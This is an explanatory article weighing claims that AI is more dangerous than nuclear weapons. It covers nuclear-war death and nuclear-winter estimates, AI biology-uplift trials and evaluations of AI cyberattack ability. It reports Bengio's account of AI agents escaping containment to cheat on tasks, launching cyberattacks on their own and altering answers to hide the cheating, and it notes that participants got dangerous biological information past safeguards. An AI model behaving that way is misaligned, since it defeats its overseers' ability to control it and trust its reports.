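# Is AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and how much security would that call for?

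## What people mean when they say AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are bombs and missile warheads that release energy by splitting or fusing the nuclei of atoms. Only governments have built them. The main obstacle is getting the fissile material that every such weapon needs, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, because producing it takes large plants that are hard to hide. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no country has used one in war since. Many strategists credit deterrence, the practice of preventing an act by threatening a response that outweighs its gains, such as the destruction of the attacker's cities.

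Since 2014, several well-known technologists have said that artificial intelligence is, or could become, more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In 2026 the argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human steering.

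People who fear mass death from AI have two different scenarios in mind. In the first, misuse, people deliberately cause the harm with AI's help, for instance by making a biological weapon. In the second, loss of control, AI systems pursue aims that their operators did not intend and cannot stop. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons disagree about which scenario they fear more, and what the comparison means depends a good deal on which one they have in mind.

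### The claims

Elon Musk made the best-known early version of this claim on 3 August 2014. Recommending *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he wrote, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (2014) reprinted the post beside a remark by Bostrom, who saw a threat to human survival in machine intelligence, but "not the way it is today". He thought the danger would come with superintelligence, roughly an AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. Bruno Olshausen, a Berkeley professor who advised an AI firm that Musk had backed, told the same outlet that no one should truly worry about AI going out of control until there was a major and unforeseeable shift in the field.

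Musk replied to his old post in September 2026, just after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of more powerful models. Musk agreed with Amodei and pointed out that he had written the post twelve years earlier, according to RIA Novosti's *Илон Маск заявил, что ИИ может быть опаснее ядерного оружия* (2026). The reply was mainly a reminder that he had said it early, and he did not say whether he would still write "potentially".

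Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, came to the comparison late and has put it much more strongly. In July 2023 he was still writing that the risks of AI were "real but manageable", as Osmonbekov recalled in *'A billion deaths'* (2026). On 27 September 2026 he told the NBC programme *Meet the Press* that AI is "certainly powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths". He also said there had never been a weapon as powerful as ill-intentioned people using the latest AI tools, but added in the same sentence that "it's pretty hard to get to 100%", presumably 100% of humanity. Osmonbekov left out that qualifier, while Scribner kept it in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"* (2026). Scribner nonetheless introduced the interview as a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, which is a bigger claim than the quoted words support, since a billion people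 is about an eighth of those alive.

Two days later, *The New York Times* published a conversation between Gates and the journalist Ezra Klein. In *'The most dangerous thing'* (2026), Constantin reported that Klein had raised the view that product liability and the companies' own interests are enough to keep AI safe. Gates could hardly believe the question. He called AI "the most dangerous thing that humans have ever gone near", and Osmonbekov quotes him as adding, "This makes nuclear weapons look like nothing."

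Gates was milder in an interview with Roberto Cetera of Vatican News on 13 October, where he said that AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and may also be more beneficial than nuclear energy. 冷眸 (2026), in *比尔·盖茨最新专访*, argued that the two claims should be read together, because Gates was describing a technology with very large harms and very large gains and did not want to predict doom. Retellings sometimes omit the hedge. The headline of Secolo d'Italia's *IA, parla Bill Gates* (2026) puts "potentially" before the benefit but not before the danger.

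Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, is often grouped with people who make this claim, but his own is different. *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI and that the world needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. That comparison is about the remedy, but an editor could easily turn it into one about the danger, and Teknisk Ukeblad ran the story, *Professor med KI-advarsel* (2026), under a headline that translates as "Is like nuclear weapons". A week later Bengio addressed the United Nations Security Council. His speech, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, calls uncontrolled AI agents "an unprecedented threat", which might mean worse than nuclear weapons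 or only unlike them. He did not rank AI above nuclear weapons in any of these remarks.

The weakest version of the claim has by far the most signatures. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Bengio, Gates and Amodei. The word "alongside" commits them only to giving both AI and nuclear war serious attention, whichever they think is the greater danger. However, the statement describes a greater harm than Gates did in 2026, because it refers to extinction and he went no further than a billion deaths.

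Some people distrust all such warnings. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, told Reuters that the big American AI companies have an interest in asking for regulation because it slows down everyone behind them and lets them keep their lead, Teknisk Ukeblad reports. The suspicion fits Musk, who runs an AI developer, better than it fits Bengio, whose non-profit LawZero has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments for work on safe AI. Even where the suspicion fits, the claim could still be true, so the suspicion is a reason to ask for evidence.

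### Five things "more dangerous" could mean

The word "dangerous" covers at least five claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- **A larger worst case.** The most harmful event that AI could cause is bigger than the most harmful event that nuclear weapons could cause. To defend this, a person has to show that the event is possible and how large it would be. How likely it is does not come into it.
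- **A higher probability of catastrophe.** This needs a threshold and a period, for example the death of a tenth of humanity before 2100. Change either and the order can change. A technology that often kills ten million people and never a billion is at the top of the list for one threshold and at the bottom for another.
- **A larger expected loss.** Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, added up over all the harms in question. A one-in-a-thousand chance of five billion deaths and a one-in-ten chance of fifty million have the same expected loss, five million deaths.
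- **More people able to use it.** Nine states have nuclear weapons. If an AI model could help a small group to kill on a similar scale, many more people could start a catastrophe, even if none of them could do more damage than a nuclear power.
- **Harder to keep under control.** A warhead is a physical object under guard, and it does not choose a target. Model weights are a file that a thief can copy without removing the original, and an agent may do things that nobody told it to do.

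Having many users and being hard to control are reasons to expect that harm is more likely, not harms in themselves. Someone could accept that AI has both traits and still consider nuclear weapons more dangerous, because existing arsenals are ready to fire and no AI system has yet killed people on anything like the scale those arsenals could. Someone else could think AI is fairly easy to control and still consider it more dangerous because of a remote chance that it causes extinction.

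Reading "more dangerous" as "higher expected loss" accounts for both size and probability, but when the worst outcome is enormous and its probability is a guess, the guess determines the result. People also disagree about what to count. If only the living matter, extinction is about eight times as bad as a billion deaths. If the generations who would never be born matter too, extinction is far worse than that, and a small difference in its probability outweighs everything else in the sum.

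Comparing firearms with nuclear weapons shows how much the answer depends on what "more dangerous" means. Far more people can use firearms, but nuclear weapons have a much worse worst case, since no gunman can destroy a city. If firearms kill roughly 250,000 people a year and a full nuclear war would kill a billion, the expected yearly deaths are equal when the chance of such a war is 250,000 divided by a billion, or 1 in 4,000 a year. Nuclear weapons have the larger expected loss only if the chance is higher than that. Two people can agree on what each weapon does and still disagree about which is "more dangerous", either because they mean different things by it or because one puts the yearly chance of war at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 10,000.

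### Which AI, and how much of the nuclear arsenal

A second ambiguity is what is being compared. On the nuclear side, a speaker may mean a single warhead, which can wreck a city; an arsenal, the hundreds or thousands of warheads that a state could fire; or a nuclear war, in which at least two states fire them and the survivors live with the fires, the fallout and perhaps a collapse of harvests. Because an arsenal is a capacity to do harm, comparing AI with an arsenal requires considering the probability of a war, whereas comparing AI with a nuclear war takes the war as given.

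On the AI side, the models that people can use today differ from systems that nobody has built yet. It is easy to win the argument by choosing the pair. Set a future superintelligence against one bomb and AI is obviously worse; set a 2014 image classifier against the Soviet and American arsenals of 1985 and the question is silly. The speakers chose these pairs, so far as their words allow one to tell:

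| Speaker | Which AI | Feared route | Nuclear side | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2014, recalled in 2026 | Future superintelligence | Loss of control, going by Bostrom's book | "Nukes", unspecified | Larger worst case |
| Gates, September and October 2026 | Models in use now | Misuse for biological and cyber attacks | Nuclear weapons as a class | Larger worst case, and more people able to use it |
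| Bengio, September 2026 | Present agents and their stronger successors | Mainly loss of control | The system of arms control | Harder to keep under control |
| Signatories of the 2023 sentence | Unspecified | Unspecified | Nuclear war | None; a shared place among priorities |

Gates is the one who says the danger has already arrived. "We crossed the cyber threshold and we crossed the bio threshold early this year," he told Klein, Constantin reports. For cyberattacks, he pointed to models that find security flaws in code that people had been checking for more than twenty years. For biology, he said that designing a new pathogen used to take the resources of a nation state, but small groups with the latest AI tools can now do it. He thinks such a pathogen could be "worse than smallpox", Osmonbekov reports. Gates also noted that anyone can take an open-source model and switch off its monitoring.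 He thinks governments are worse placed than they were with the bomb, because they built up technical expertise around nuclear weapons over decades, whereas AI came out of private companies.

Gates did not give a probability in these interviews, since "powerful enough to" describes only a capacity. He came closest in an August 2026 memo, quoted by Scribner, where he saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the present course. But his concern in the memo was at least partly about inequality, and an outcome can be bad on balance without mass death. His strongest line is also his vaguest, because it doesn't specify what "nuclear weapons" means. If it means one warhead, then a billion deaths, supposing the figure is right, would make it look small. If it means an all-out war between the United States and Russia, the comparison depends on how many people such a war would kill.

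Gates and Bengio also differ over what today's systems can do by themselves. Gates sees misuse as the imminent risk and loss of control as more distant. He thinks a kill switch would not be enough, partly because, in Osmonbekov's account, AI cannot yet seize computers and resist attempts to shut it down. He wants monitoring instead, with records that let the authorities see how people are using the models. Bengio told the Security Council that in recent months agents from leading companies had broken out of their containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Both descriptions can be true, because escaping a test environment demonstrates much less capability than keeping control of machines while their owners try to switch the agent off.

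Still, Gates and Bengio are comparing nuclear weapons with different things. Gates is talking about AI that people use to attack others, and for him the new element is how many people could do so. Deterrence would still partly work against them, because police and armed forces can threaten attackers they can identify, but the threat would have little effect on a group that expects to stay hidden or is willing to die. The AI agents Bengio describes have no cities to lose, and it is unclear what anyone could threaten them with.

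## How many people a nuclear war could kill

Gates told Klein that AI makes nuclear weapons look like nothing. Judging that claim requires an estimate of how many people a nuclear war would kill. Published estimates run from tens of millions to more than five billion, mostly because of uncertainty about how many warheads would fall on cities and how far smoke from the fires would cool the planet.

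### The arsenals in 2026

Nine states had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Armed forces had deployed 4,012, and SIPRI thinks 2,100 to 2,200 of those were on ballistic missiles at high alert. The world had more than 70,000 warheads at the peak in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. The total is still falling, but only because states are dismantling retired warheads. The United States and Russia own about 86% of the total, according to a Federation of American Scientists estimate quoted in The Washington Times (2026).

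No treaty now limits those two arsenals. New START, which held each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, expired in February 2026. The podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two sides were not talking. In November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented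 summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. The United States and Russia could both expand their deployed forces fairly quickly by putting more warheads on missiles they already have.

### One detonation

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a yield of about 15 kilotons, equivalent to 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Estimates of the deaths by the end of 1945 range from about 70,000 to 140,000, partly because the fire destroyed many of the records.

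A nuclear explosion kills in three main ways. Heat arrives first, as a flash that burns skin and can set things alight kilometres away. A shock wave follows, knocking down buildings and starting more fires by breaking stoves, gas pipes and wiring. The third is radiation, some immediate and some from fallout. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, explains that a burst at or near the ground pulverises buildings and soil and carries the debris up into the mushroom cloud. Much of this debris falls within a day as highly radioactive dust.

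Fallout deaths depend heavily on how high the warheads explode. The Hiroshima bomb went off about 600 metres up, too high for the fireball to touch the ground, so local fallout was light. An attack on buried missile silos would use ground bursts, which could contaminate land for hundreds of kilometres downwind. But the radiation fades quickly. By a common rule of thumb, it falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth of what it was after one hour. Many people who had a basement and knew to stay in it for several days could therefore survive.

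The damage a nuclear bomb does depends on where it falls as well as how powerful it is. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb but burned only about a quarter as much area. According to the National Academies committee, researchers suspect that hills shielded part of Nagasaki from the heat and that there was less to burn.

Most modern warheads are several times more powerful than either bomb, but the damage grows more slowly than the energy released. The radius at which the blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of that energy. A 100-kiloton warhead releases 6.7 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, which gives 1.9 times the radius and 3.5 times the area.

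Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues published the best-known recent estimate of deaths from nuclear war in 2022, in the journal *Nature Food*. In one scenario, 250 warheads of 15 kilotons explode over cities in India and Pakistan and kill 52 million people directly. With 100-kiloton warheads the figure is 127 million, or about 500,000 per warhead, which is a reasonable guess at what one such weapon would do to a large, crowded city today. In the US-Russia scenario, 4,400 of these 100-kiloton warheads kill 360 million people directly. The average is lower, about 82,000 per warhead, presumably because after the first few hundred the targets are smaller towns or places already in ruins. These are deaths from the explosions, so fallout would add to them.

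### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear winter is global cooling caused by soot from cities burned in a nuclear war. It could kill far more people than the explosions, including people in countries that took no part in the war. For it to happen, a series of steps all have to go a certain way, and the quantity that matters most is how much soot ends up in the stratosphere, the dry layer of air that begins somewhere between 7 and 20 km up. In simplified form:

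soot in the stratosphere = warheads on cities × area each one burns × fuel per square kilometre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of the soot that gets high enough

Because the terms are multiplied together, modest errors in several of them produce a large error in the result. If four terms are each half as large as a modeller assumed, the correct result is a sixteenth of the estimate.

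Soot stays in the air longer if it reaches the stratosphere, because there is almost no rain there to wash it out. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within about a week, while particles in the stratosphere stay for a year to several years. Soot can also climb after it is in the air, because it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which then rises. According to the National Academies committee, satellites observed smoke from the Australian wildfires climbing from 14 to 30 km between January and March 2020. In Mills and colleagues' *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), the soot from 100 small bombs took 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its starting amount.

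The soot then blocks sunlight and cools the land. Xia and colleagues simulated six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, in a global climate model. They fed the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight into one model of maize, rice, wheat and soybeans and another of sea fisheries. Temperatures over the world's cropland fell by up to 1.5°C in the mildest case and up to 14.8°C in the worst. For comparison, the world was about 5°C colder than now during the last ice age. The earth science magazine Eos describes another simulation of a US-Russia war, in which sunlight at the surface fell by about 75% and rain and snow by about 58%.

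With 5 million tonnes of soot, the calories from the four crops fell by 7% over the first five years, a bigger drop than any in the United Nations' records, which go back to 1961. With 47 million tonnes the loss reached 50%, and with 150 million tonnes about 90%. Fish could not make up for the lost crops, because catches fell too and wild sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

To estimate deaths from the calorie figures, Xia and colleagues had to guess how people would behave. They assumed that countries stop trading food, that people eat the stored food in the first year, and that farmers give half of their animals' grain to people. Each country then feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 kilocalories a day, and everyone else gets nothing. The last column of the table shows how many people are left without food at the end of the second year.

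| War | Warheads on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India-Pakistan | 100 of 15 kt | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India-Pakistan | 250 of 15 kt | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India-Pakistan | 250 of 50 kt | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India-Pakistan | 250 of 100 kt | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India-Pakistan | 500 of 100 kt | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
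| US and allies-Russia | 4,400 of 100 kt | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

News reports usually cite this work's estimates of more than two billion deaths from an India-Pakistan war and more than five billion from a US-Russia war. Both come from the table's larger scenarios. The India-Pakistan scenario uses 500 warheads, but recent estimates put the two countries' combined arsenals at fewer than 400. The US-Russia scenario puts 4,400 warheads on urban targets, more than all nine nuclear-armed states had deployed in January 2026. The US and Russia have thousands more in reserve, but in a real war some warheads would be aimed at silos, airfields and submarine bases, where there is less to burn. The calculation uses the 2010 world population of 6.7 billion, however, so the same percentages would mean more deaths today.

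The assumptions about trade and sharing matter as much as the weather, at least in the smaller wars. By the same method, ending the food trade in 2010 without a war would have left about 5% of people, or roughly 350 million, without enough domestic food. That is more than the 255 million in the mildest war scenario, where people eat some of the grain now fed to animals. Xia and colleagues found that even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. Nobody expects that, but it means the famine toll of a regional war could range from almost nothing to 2.5 billion, depending on what governments do. With 150 million tonnes of soot, there would be too little food for sharing to prevent famine.

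The model also leaves out greenhouses, a switch to hardier crops and emergency foods such as seaweed, all of which would save lives. It leaves out radioactive farmland and shortages of fuel and fertiliser too, which would add to the deaths.

### The dispute over soot

Xia and colleagues assumed a given amount of soot was already in the stratosphere. The most disputed part of the subject is whether burning cities would put it there.

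Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first nuclear weapons, modelled the fires instead of assuming how much soot would reach high altitude (*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, 2018). They took the mildest war in the table, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs, and simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire, the rise of the smoke and then the climate. The fires made 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual figure of 5 million, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 km, where rain removes it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter, and statistically significant cooling was mostly in the high Arctic and lasted no more than five years.

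As a check, they also put 5 million tonnes of soot directly at 9 to 13 km in their climate model, and it cooled about as much as the earlier models had. So the two sides largely agree about what high-altitude soot does to the climate, but disagree about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), a working paper from Nagasaki University, also traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow.

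A firestorm sends smoke much higher than an ordinary large fire, in which the wind pushes a front through the city. In a firestorm, many fires merge into one column of rising air that sucks in wind from all sides, and nearly everything inside it burns. Hiroshima had a firestorm, and so did Hamburg after the incendiary raid of July 1943. One later estimate put the height of the Hamburg plume at 9 to 12 km.

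Alan Robock of Rutgers, a co-author of the 2022 famine paper, and colleagues objected that the fires in the Los Alamos simulations were too weak. Reisner and colleagues' *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019) lists four complaints: too little fuel, too much wind, no heat from water vapour condensing in the plume, and too short a simulation. The Los Alamos group ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel. They said their wind, at 2.4 metres per second, was gentle enough for a firestorm, and that a short run is enough because the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere is emitted early. They conceded that the condensation question needs more research. They agreed that their fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that one is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres, where most buildings are concrete.

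The complaint about condensation is serious, because later simulations found that heat from condensing vapour can lift a plume by several kilometres. The complaint about fuel also looks stronger than it would from the soot totals alone. Los Alamos reached 3.7 million tonnes by assuming, as a deliberate upper bound, that all the burned fuel turned into soot. Real fires turn only a small share of their fuel into soot, so an estimate of 5 million tonnes based on realistic shares implies far more fuel, and therefore a hotter fire and a higher plume. Assuming full conversion raises the amount of soot but cannot compensate for a fire too cool to lift it.

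A third group got results between the two. Wagman and colleagues' *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) simulated individual fire plumes for the same 100-bomb war and put the soot into a climate model. According to ZME Science, the simulated world cooled by 1 to 1.5°C if the bombs hit dense city centres, but there was little or no effect if they started only suburban fires. The cooling therefore depends mainly on how much fuel is under the bombs, and nobody has good maps of that for the cities in question.

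Wildfires offer a partial test of whether smoke from a nuclear war would reach the stratosphere. The National Academies committee compared estimates of the smoke produced by the Australian fires of 2019–2020 with estimates of the smoke that reached the stratosphere, and found that 28% got there, give or take 27 percentage points. Smoke clearly can rise that high, but only about 2.5% of the Australian smoke was soot. Some nuclear war simulations have assumed pure soot, which rises faster and stays up longer.

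The National Academies committee did not settle the dispute. It ran no models of its own, excluded fallout and estimated no death toll for any scenario. It did propose four baseline scenarios for future work: 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. Even the largest is less than half the size of the US-Russia war that Xia and colleagues used. The committee called the ability to simulate the climate relatively robust, and found the biggest gaps in fires and their emissions, and in ecosystems and human behaviour. It wants several groups to model the same scenarios and compare the results.

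The least certain physical step is how much soot the fires would make and lift into the stratosphere. That alone could determine whether a regional war causes a global famine or a local disaster. The uncertainty is less reassuring for a war between the United States and Russia. The Los Alamos simulations covered only 100 small bombs on South Asian cities, and Eos quotes Reisner himself calling the climate effect of a nuclear exchange unresolved. Even if the figure of 150 million tonnes is ten times too high, the remaining 15 million tonnes is still close to the second row of the table, where more than 900 million people have no food.

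Forecasting studies of these risks often define a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a short period, which today means about 820 million people. The 360 million direct deaths in the US-Russia scenario are less than half of that. Fallout and the collapse of trade and medicine might raise the toll to that threshold, and a large amount of soot would raise it far higher. Gates's billion deaths would not make such a war look like nothing, with or without the soot, because a billion is about three times the direct toll and less than a fifth of the toll with a severe nuclear winter.

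### Why extinction is unlikely

Few researchers who study nuclear winter expect it to kill everyone. In the worst scenario of Xia and colleagues, about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people still have food at the end of the second year. In most countries, fewer than a quarter of the population would survive. Australia does much better because its wheat harvest holds up in the model, and New Zealand also suffers less than most. Both are far from the likely targets, nearly all of which are in the Northern Hemisphere. The cold would be worst in the first few years and mostly gone after ten to fifteen.

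Causing human extinction would also be much harder than killing a very large number of people. If a war killed 99.9% of today's population, about eight million people would be left, which is in the range of estimates for the world's population when farming began. To kill them too, the disaster would have to reach people on remote islands, people with large food stores and people who live by fishing, and keep killing for years after the war.

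Several things could make that less far-fetched. The southern refuges might fail, for example if Australia became a target, or if its harvests did worse than the model predicts. That prediction depends on treating all wheat as spring wheat, which misses some of the damage cold does to winter wheat. The survivors might not be able to farm without imported fuel, fertiliser and spare parts, or might fight over what was left. A pandemic could break out among starving people.

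Damage to the ozone layer is harder to judge. Soot heats the stratosphere, and the heat speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone, so more ultraviolet light would reach crops and people as the sky cleared. The National Academies committee found that no nuclear war study yet includes all the known chemistry, and the missing reactions could make the losses worse. Even so, ozone loss would threaten the species only if it ruined food production almost everywhere, on land and at sea, for longer than the survivors' stored food lasted.

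## How AI could cause deaths on the same scale

Estimates of nuclear deaths start from weapons that exist and effects that physicists can measure. An AI model is software, so it can kill large numbers of people only through something else, such as a virus or nuclear missiles. Every such route takes several steps, and it fails if any one of them fails.

If an attack needs five steps to go right and the attackers have a 50% chance at each, they succeed about 3% of the time. If AI raises their chance to 80% at two of the steps, they succeed 8% of the time. Most attempts still fail at the other three steps, and if one of those is close to impossible, the AI makes hardly any difference. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools. Most of the evidence is about uplift at single steps, which is far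 from enough to estimate how many people would die.

### A pandemic made with AI help

To cause a pandemic deliberately, people would have to choose a pathogen (a virus or other organism that causes disease), obtain or build it, produce it in a form that still infects people, and release it without getting caught. The pathogen would then have to keep spreading while governments tried to stop it. Unlike a bomb, an infection that passes easily between people multiplies after it is released, so a small group could in principle cause as many deaths as a large war.

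The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, around 3% of the world's population. To kill a tenth of humanity today, a disease would have to infect, say, half of all people and kill a fifth of those. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected, so a death rate that high has a precedent. Infecting half of humanity is harder for such a deadly disease, because frightened people stay at home and governments close borders.

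AI helps most with the work that people do on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use several frontier models from 2025, and the others had only the internet. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

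In laboratory work, however, novices with AI did not finish the core tasks more often than novices without it in the largest public trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal lab experience, most of them undergraduates, tried to teach themselves five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, without an instructor or a written protocol. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Four of the 77 (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet.

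With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that the AI group did about 1.4 times as well, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI hindered participants. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group rated the models less helpful in week eight than in week two.

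Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and lab notebooks and found that such results are only partly explained by tacit knowledge, the skill that people get from practice and cannot pick up by reading. In one of the core tasks, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had a plan that could have worked, which puts the success rate at 41%, about twice what the original count implied. That rate may be too high for beginners in general, since the people who planned correctly were perhaps the abler ones. But many of the others failed after the models had given them wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer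 make these mistakes. A repeat of the trial with current models could well have a different result.

Other researchers doubt that tacit knowledge was ever much protection. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational lab skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. But explosives, unlike pathogens, do not have to stay alive or spread. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo failed in its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s, even though it had money, trained scientists and years to work.

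AI developers have set their own thresholds for this risk. Anthropic had reserved stricter protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In its trials, participants planning a biological weapon did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Sonnet 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Partly because of such trials, as Zhang and colleagues note, the company released Opus 4 under those protections in May 2025. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but did not say that it had. OpenAI draws a similar line at models that give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

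An uplift figure also depends on what the model is compared with. The company Reflection tested whether its new model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available, did. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the trial was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no lab work. This kind of comparison can help a company decide whether another release would add to the danger. It can't show how much existing models have already added, because a new model could be no more helpful than Kimi K3 and still be far more helpful than a search engine.

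Most of these trials recruited beginners, who may not be the main concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). The wording is cautious because research that could support a weapon is often ordinary research as well. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, puts the number of cases at five.

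AI already speeds up the reading, planning and troubleshooting. People still have to do the lab work and get the materials without attracting attention, and they cannot know how a new pathogen would spread among humans until it does. The most common obstacle is probably that few people want to cause a pandemic, and fewer of those have any training. None of these trials tested Gates's stronger claim that a small group can now design something worse than smallpox.

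### Cyberattacks on essential services

A hacker who wants to shut down a power grid needs a software flaw, working code that exploits it, a way through the victim's network to the machines that control the equipment, and enough engineering knowledge to do damage there. Even a successful attack kills people only later, when hospitals run out of generator fuel or a city has no clean water. An attack on banks would kill even less directly, through shops that cannot take payments and suppliers that stop delivering. In both cases, the death toll depends on how long the failure lasts.

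AI has improved fastest at the first two steps. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely because of its hacking ability. The fullest review of the public evidence, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

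The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just as companies began checking their software with Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free use for that effort, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI concluded that the model is very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but that older models were already very good at it.

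Getting through a network used to require a skilled human team, and that is changing too. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. These simulated networks have no security staff trying to remove an intruder. In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute cut this estimate to 4.7 months in February, and that the newest models then exceeded that faster trend as well.

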